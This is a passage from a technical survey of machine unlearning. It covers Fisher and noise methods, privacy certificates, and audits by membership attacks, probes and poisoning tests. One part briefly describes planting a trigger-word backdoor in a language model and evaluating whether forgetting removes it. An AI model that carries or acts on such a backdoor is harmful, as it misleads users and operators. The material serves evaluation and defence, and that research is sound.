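Several newer methods choose the direction of a weight change by other means and use Fisher scores to limit the change. One option is to start from a task vector, which is the change in weights from fine-tuning on some data. Subtracting the forget set's task vector weakens what the model learned from that set, but also harms knowledge the model should keep. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore rescales the vector separately for each weight, using either absolute gradients or the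 diagonal Fisher.

*FIRM* (2026) combines task vectors from several organisations that can't share their data. Some hold text to forget and others hold text to retain. Each trains an adapter and computes a diagonal empirical Fisher on its own data, and a central server merges the results.

*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes a diagonal Fisher step for removing a single record among its baselines. The step divides each weight's gradient difference by that weight's average squared gradient plus 0.01. In a large network, most squared gradients may be well below 0.01, in which case the step divides by about 0.01 for nearly every weight and so treats them alike. Gu and colleagues' noise probably has the same problem.

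In image generators, the aim of unlearning is usually to remove a concept, such as a style or an object, rather than the influence of particular training images. *PECKER* (2026) criticises existing methods for diffusion models, the main type of image generator, for updating too many weights. It also says that research on which weights matter is less developed than research on which inputs or training examples matter.

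## What stronger tests find in networks that were said to have forgotten

Several groups have audited forgetting methods with harder tests than the methods' designers ran. Only some of these audits include Fisher-based or noise-based methods. Most of the methods tested have no guarantee, so it also matters whether a guarantee would have ruled out the leaks the audits found.

A membership test here tries to tell networks that forgot an example from networks that never saw it. If half of the tested networks are of each kind, an (ε,δ) guarantee relative to retraining, with δ close to zero, limits the accuracy of any such test to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. When the guarantee at ε = 1 comes from adding Gaussian noise once, the limit is 55%.

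### A membership test fitted to each example

The usual membership inference attack applies one rule to all examples. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows that this overstates how well a network has forgotten, because some images are much easier to classify than others.

Suppose that networks that were never trained on a clear photograph of a dog give the correct label a probability of 0.95, while networks that trained on it and then forgot it give 0.99. For a blurred photograph, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.45 separates the two kinds of network on the blurred photograph, but on the clear one it classes both kinds as having trained on it and forgotten it. Any single threshold gets at most three of the four cases right, whereas a separate threshold for each photograph can get all four.

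U-LiRA, the unlearning likelihood ratio attack, builds a separate rule for each example:

1. Train many networks on data that include the example, then make them forget it.
2. Train many others without it.
3. Record each network's probability p for the correct label as ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
4. Fit one Gaussian to each group's values.
5. Compare how likely the attacked network's value is under the two Gaussians.

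For the blurred photograph, the Gaussians are centred at −0.85 (never seen) and 0.41 (forgotten). If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacked network gives p = 0.50, the photograph's value is 0. That value is three times as likely under the "forgotten" Gaussian, so the attacker estimates a 75% probability that the network trained on the photograph.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each forgetting method on 40 forget sets per network, which gave 10,240 scrubbed networks per method. Each forget set held 200 images from one class. They fitted the Gaussians on half of the scrubbed networks and attacked the other half. Before any forgetting, U-LiRA and the average test were both right more than 78% of the time. The two best methods were ℓ1-sparse and SCRUB, which trains a network to match the original's outputs on the retained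 data but not on the forget set. These methods brought the average test's accuracy below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the average test's. The two tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the average test, which needs less computation, can still help to choose between methods.

Averages also hide harm to individual examples. Every method made some forgotten images easier to detect. Several also exposed retained images, perhaps because these methods train further on those images. One method, which raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retained data, made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify. A certificate, even the one for noisy fine-tuning, would not have prevented this harm to retained images, because it covers only the forget set.

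Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones: random strings, invented private details and false answers. They then made it forget one of the planted groups. In the test that used further training on retained data, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%, except on the random strings. The strings were hardest to detect after two epochs. More forgetting made their loss unnaturally high, so they became easier to detect again. The researchers then tried to prevent this by no longer applying the forgetting step to a string once its probability had fallen to the level of an unseen string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, because forgetting the remaining strings kept lowering the probabilities of those already left out.

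An accuracy of 80% exceeds the 73% limit, so a guarantee of ε = 1 relative to retraining would have excluded this leak.

Hayes and colleagues tested no Fisher-based or noise-based method. In principle, adding noise to the weights defends against U-LiRA by widening the Gaussians. For the blurred photograph, an attacker is right 89% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5, but 66% of the time if noise raises it to 1.5. This defence works only if the networks that never saw the photograph have the same spread. If they are ordinary retrained networks, the extra spread helps the attacker identify the scrubbed ones.

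U-LiRA can also miss leaks when the values don't follow a Gaussian distribution. In an artificial example with two peaks, it was right 58% of the time, and fitting a more flexible curve raised that to nearly 80%.

More recent studies find the same weakness in average tests. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), the average test understated how much the network leaked about individual examples in 48 of 54 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 53 of 54 on CIFAR-100. For forgetting individual CIFAR-10 images, no method did clearly better against U-LiRA than leaving the network unchanged. Forgetting a whole class isn't necessarily safer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports U-LiRA accuracies between 67.7% and 98.3% after different methods removed a CIFAR-10 class, although the attacker had only a few networks to estimate each distribution from.

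### Noise in a competition and a benchmark

Nearly 1,200 teams entered a forgetting competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The organisers scored forgetting against a formal definition and combined that score with the network's usefulness. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues report that the best entries beat existing methods and that the leaders' ranking stayed stable under several variations of the scoring.

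Two of the top seven entries relied on noise. The third-place team added noise to the convolutional layers, trained on the retained data, and added noise again near the end. The seventh-place team replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, then repeatedly added noise to different layers while training on the retained data. Both methods resemble noisy fine-tuning but lack the clipping and noise calculation that its proof requires.

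Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, compared the top seven entries with eleven other methods, including Fisher forgetting. They tested each method on nine combinations of five image datasets and two kinds of network. The forget set was a random 10% of the training data. For each method and combination, they tried 300 settings and applied the best to ten networks trained from different seeds.

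Fisher forgetting failed in all nine combinations, meaning that in each one it did not produce a usable network from at least one of the ten starting networks. Influence unlearning failed in six. Unlike Foster and colleagues, who saw Fisher forgetting collapse in a similar way, Cadet and colleagues report searching for good settings, which makes poor tuning a less convincing explanation. However, their search may not have included small enough noise values, since nearly zero noise would have returned the original network, which works well.

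The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Attack accuracy is for the average membership test, where 50% is guessing.

| Method | Retained accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 98% | 56% | 73% | – |
| Retrained model | 100% | 55% | 55% | 49% | 1 |
| Further training on retained data | 98% | 55% | 54% | 50% | 5.2 |
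| Transposing convolution filters, then training | 99% | 53% | 53% | 49% | 11.8 |
| Resetting weights with small gradients, then training | 91% | 38% | 38% | 50% | 4.5 |
| Repeated noise injection | 99% | 45% | 45% | 49% | 3.7 |
| Noise before and near the end of training | 98% | 43% | 43% | 50% | 6.2 |

Both noise methods made the attack no better than guessing, but lost 10 to 12 points of test accuracy relative to retraining. Further training without noise did equally well against the attack and lost only one point. In the 2019 experiments of Golatkar and colleagues, the network forgot almost nothing of the forget set after further training, so the result clearly depends on the settings. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 81% with repeated noise injection, 82% with further training and 87% with retraining.

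The average test can't show whether the noise gave individual images extra protection. Even with retrained networks, it labelled 10% of the forget set as training data for all ten seeds, so those images resemble training data whichever network is tested. Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA only on the best-performing methods, using 640 networks per method on CIFAR-10. Transposing filters and resetting the weights that had small gradients both resisted it. These results differ from the failures that Hayes and colleagues found, perhaps because both methods disrupt a large part of the network before training it again.

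### Removing poisoned data

An attacker can poison a training set by changing some of its examples so that the network misbehaves. Poisoning is a good test of forgetting because its effect can be obvious even when the poisoned examples look harmless. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2024) poisoned image classifiers and language models, then gave eight forgetting methods all the poisoned examples as the forget set. One method, noisy gradient descent, adds Gaussian noise while training on the retained data.

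They used four kinds of poison:

- Targeted poison makes a network misclassify one chosen test image.
- A backdoor makes a language model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word, such as "Disney", appears.
- Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on all test images.
- Gaussian poison adds faint random noise to training inputs. It does almost no harm, but leaves a trace that a tester can measure.

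To measure that trace, the tester keeps the noise ξ added to each example. After the forgetting, the tester computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the clean input, and then

I = g · ξ / (s‖g‖)

where s is the standard deviation of the added noise. If the network has no connection with ξ, the values of I follow a standard Gaussian with mean zero. If it still depends on the poison, their mean is usually above zero.

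A mean of 0.2 would barely help an attacker who tests a single example, since the best guess would be right only 54% of the time. But over 500 poisoned examples, the average of I has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. The tester needs only one poisoned training run, whereas U-LiRA needs hundreds of networks.

None of the eight methods removed all four kinds of poison, even with a relatively large computing budget. The methods that succeeded varied with the poison and the task. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods currently offer little benefit over retraining. Adding noise during training therefore doesn't ensure forgetting unless the amount of noise has a proven relation to the influence it must hide.

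A certificate of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for the whole forget set would have made such a clear trace very unlikely. A retrained network gives an average 4.5 standard deviations above zero about four times in a million. The certificate limits a scrubbed network's chance of doing so to 2.72 times that figure plus δ, or about once in 50,000 runs. A certificate for one example at a time would be much weaker here because the test combines 500 examples.

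Other studies find that the outcome depends heavily on the type of poison. In *MUBox* (2025), most methods neutralised simple backdoors in a ResNet-18, but several worked poorly on flipped labels. One method maintained test accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

Retraining is the wrong standard when the operator has found only some of the poisoned data, because selective synaptic dampening can do better. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested a backdoor in which a small pattern in an image triggers the wrong label. With 1% of the training data manipulated, retraining failed even when the operator had identified 80% of the poisoned images, because the network relearned the backdoor from the remaining 20%. Dampening removed it with only 10% identified. The poisoned images share one trigger, so shrinking the weights that respond to it in a few images probably disables it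 for all of them.

Dampening also makes the network less accurate. In the poison-removal tests in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), it lowered accuracy by 5.68% on average, compared with 1.41% for a variant that is less sensitive to outliers.

Poisoned training data can also increase the computation that certified removal needs. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues in which the attacker plants examples and later asks the operator to delete them. The examples make the error of the removal step as large as possible, which uses up the error the certificate allows and forces the operator to retrain more often. The certificate still holds, but removal saves much less computation than expected.

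### Slightly altered images

A scrubbed network may treat a forgotten photograph exactly as a retrained one does, yet still recognise slightly altered copies of it. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge. Let M be the scrubbed network, A the retrained one, y the correct label of a forgotten image x, and x′ a random alteration of x within a small distance τ. The scrubbed network has residual knowledge of x if

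Pr(M(x′) = y) > Pr(A(x′) = y)

For example, the scrubbed and retrained networks might both misclassify the original photograph, so a test on it would show no difference between them. But the scrubbed network might correctly label 30 of 100 altered copies, and the retrained one only 5.

On CIFAR-10, image alterations of size 0.03 revealed residual knowledge for more than 7% of the forget set. Hsu and colleagues found this problem across existing methods in a comparison that included Fisher forgetting. Some of the 7% may be ordinary variation, because two networks retrained with different seeds also disagree on some altered images.

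Hsu and colleagues argue that disagreement near forgotten images is unavoidable in high dimensions. They treat each image as a point on a sphere of radius 1 and consider the region where the scrubbed and retrained networks give different labels. On a sphere in three dimensions, extending a hemisphere by 0.03 in every direction increases its share of the surface from 50% to 51.5%. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same extension increases it to about 95%. A hemisphere grows the least of any region that covers half the sphere, so if two networks disagree on half of the sphere, nearly every point is close to one on which they disagree.

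Their theorem combines this geometry with an (ε,δ) guarantee. It gives the following lower bound on the probability that the networks disagree on an image or on some alteration within distance τ:

[ 2δ / (1 − e^(−ε)) ] · { 1 − O[ √(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2) ] }

where d is the number of dimensions. As d grows, the expression in braces approaches 1. But with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the first factor is only about 0.00003, so the theorem promises very little for a strong certificate.

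The theorem also assumes that the networks agree on at most half of the sphere. This is less extreme than it sounds, because most points on the sphere look like random static, and networks that agree on nearly all real photographs might still disagree there. But exact retraining satisfies the guarantee for every ε and δ, so the guarantee alone doesn't imply any disagreement, and the theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about agreement. Disagreement is also broader than residual knowledge, because it includes cases where only the retrained network gives the correct label.

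A certificate for the weights covers altered images, because altering an image and giving it to the network is another readout function. If retrained networks recognise 5% of the altered copies, scrubbed networks with ε = 1 can recognise at most 13.6% on average. Hsu and colleagues' stronger statements are about particular networks, where the ratio of probabilities can exceed the usual limit in rare cases.

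As a remedy, Hsu and colleagues fine-tune the scrubbed network with a penalty for recognising altered images from the forget set. An operator would have to keep the penalty small for images that a retrained network still recognises, or the scrubbed network could fail to recognise them suspiciously often.

### What the inner layers still contain

A classifier's last layer turns a vector of features z, computed by the earlier layers, into a score for each class:

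score = v · z + b

where v is the class's weight vector and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose dog photographs give the dog class a score of 12 and no other class more than 10. Lowering the dog bias by 20 reduces the score to −8, and the network never answers "dog" again. The features haven't changed, so anyone with the weights can train a new last layer that recognises dogs.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that several methods rely partly on such a shift. They made a five-layer network forget CIFAR-10 classes, then measured how much of the forgotten classes' structure remained in each layer and how much the other classes were damaged. Existing methods, including selective synaptic dampening, often scored close to zero or below, so they had either left the forgotten class largely intact or damaged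 the others as much. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) similarly reports that methods mainly turn the last layer's weights away from the forgotten classes while preserving those classes' features.

Testers usually look for remaining information about a forgotten class with a linear probe. They freeze the earlier layers, train a new linear classifier on those layers' features with the original labels, and measure its accuracy on the forgotten class. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a ResNet-18 treated with selective synaptic dampening classified no images from the forgotten CIFAR-10 class correctly, but a probe classified 70.2% of them correctly. The probe's accuracy was 98.2% on the original network and 45.1% on a retrained one, so dampening closed only about half of the gap between the two. After another method, POUR-P, the probe's accuracy was 83.4%.

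A probe's score means little on its own, as the 45.1% shows. A network that has never seen a dog still learns about fur, legs and ears from other animals, and those features help to separate dogs from ships. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore compares the probe's score with the score from a retrained network. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) found that a different probe could recognise forgotten classes from a retrained network's features too. Making a class unrecognisable to any probe is a stricter goal than matching retraining, and may damage features that other classes need.

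Unlike Golatkar and colleagues' bound for queries, a certificate for the weights also covers the inner layers, but its strength depends on how the operator obtained it. If the operator adds Gaussian noise once, at ε = 1, a probe's average accuracy on scrubbed networks can differ from its accuracy on retrained networks by at most about 11 points. The probe could then average no more than 56% on scrubbed networks, which would have ruled out the 70.2%. The general definition at ε = 1 is weaker and allows an average accuracy of up to about 80%.

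Another response is to edit the features instead of the weights. In *Representation Unlearning*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that weight-changing methods, including Fisher forgetting, dampening and noisy gradient descent, work less well as networks and tasks become more complex. They instead train a small extra layer that removes information about the forget set from the features before the last layer uses them. However, the original weights don't change, so anyone who obtains them can skip the extra layer and recover everything the original network learned.

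### What weights alone can prove

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that even an auditor with full access to the weights can't tell for certain whether a particular example contributed to them. Each training step depends only on the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a batch contains the disputed photograph, with gradient 1, and another image with gradient 3. A batch of two other images, with gradients 0 and 4, has the same average of 2, so the network would take the same step.

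If an operator can replace every training batch that contained a particular photograph with one that lacks it but changes the weights in almost the same way, they can write a training log that omits the photograph and still ends at nearly the same weights. They could then leave the network unchanged and present the log as proof that it never used the photograph. For the same reason, an honest operator can't prove from the weights alone that the photograph played no part.

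Forging a training log defeats any definition that requires only that the weights could have arisen without the example. The (ε,δ) definition compares how likely the procedure is to produce each result with and without the example. A forged log is evidence that training without the example could lead to these weights, but not that it would do so about as often. With Gaussian noise, every weight vector is possible whether or not the example was in the data, so the certificate comes entirely from the limit on how much the probabilities differ.

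U-LiRA also evaluates the procedure, which is why it needs so many networks. It can show that a forgetting method usually leaks, but not that an operator ran the method on a particular network. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* suggests restricting the training process so that substitute batches are harder to find. To verify a noise-based certificate, an auditor would have to check that the operator clipped the weights as the proof requires, drew fresh noise at the stated scale, and kept no copy of it. If the noise was added only once, anyone with a copy of it could subtract it and recover the weights it was meant to hide.
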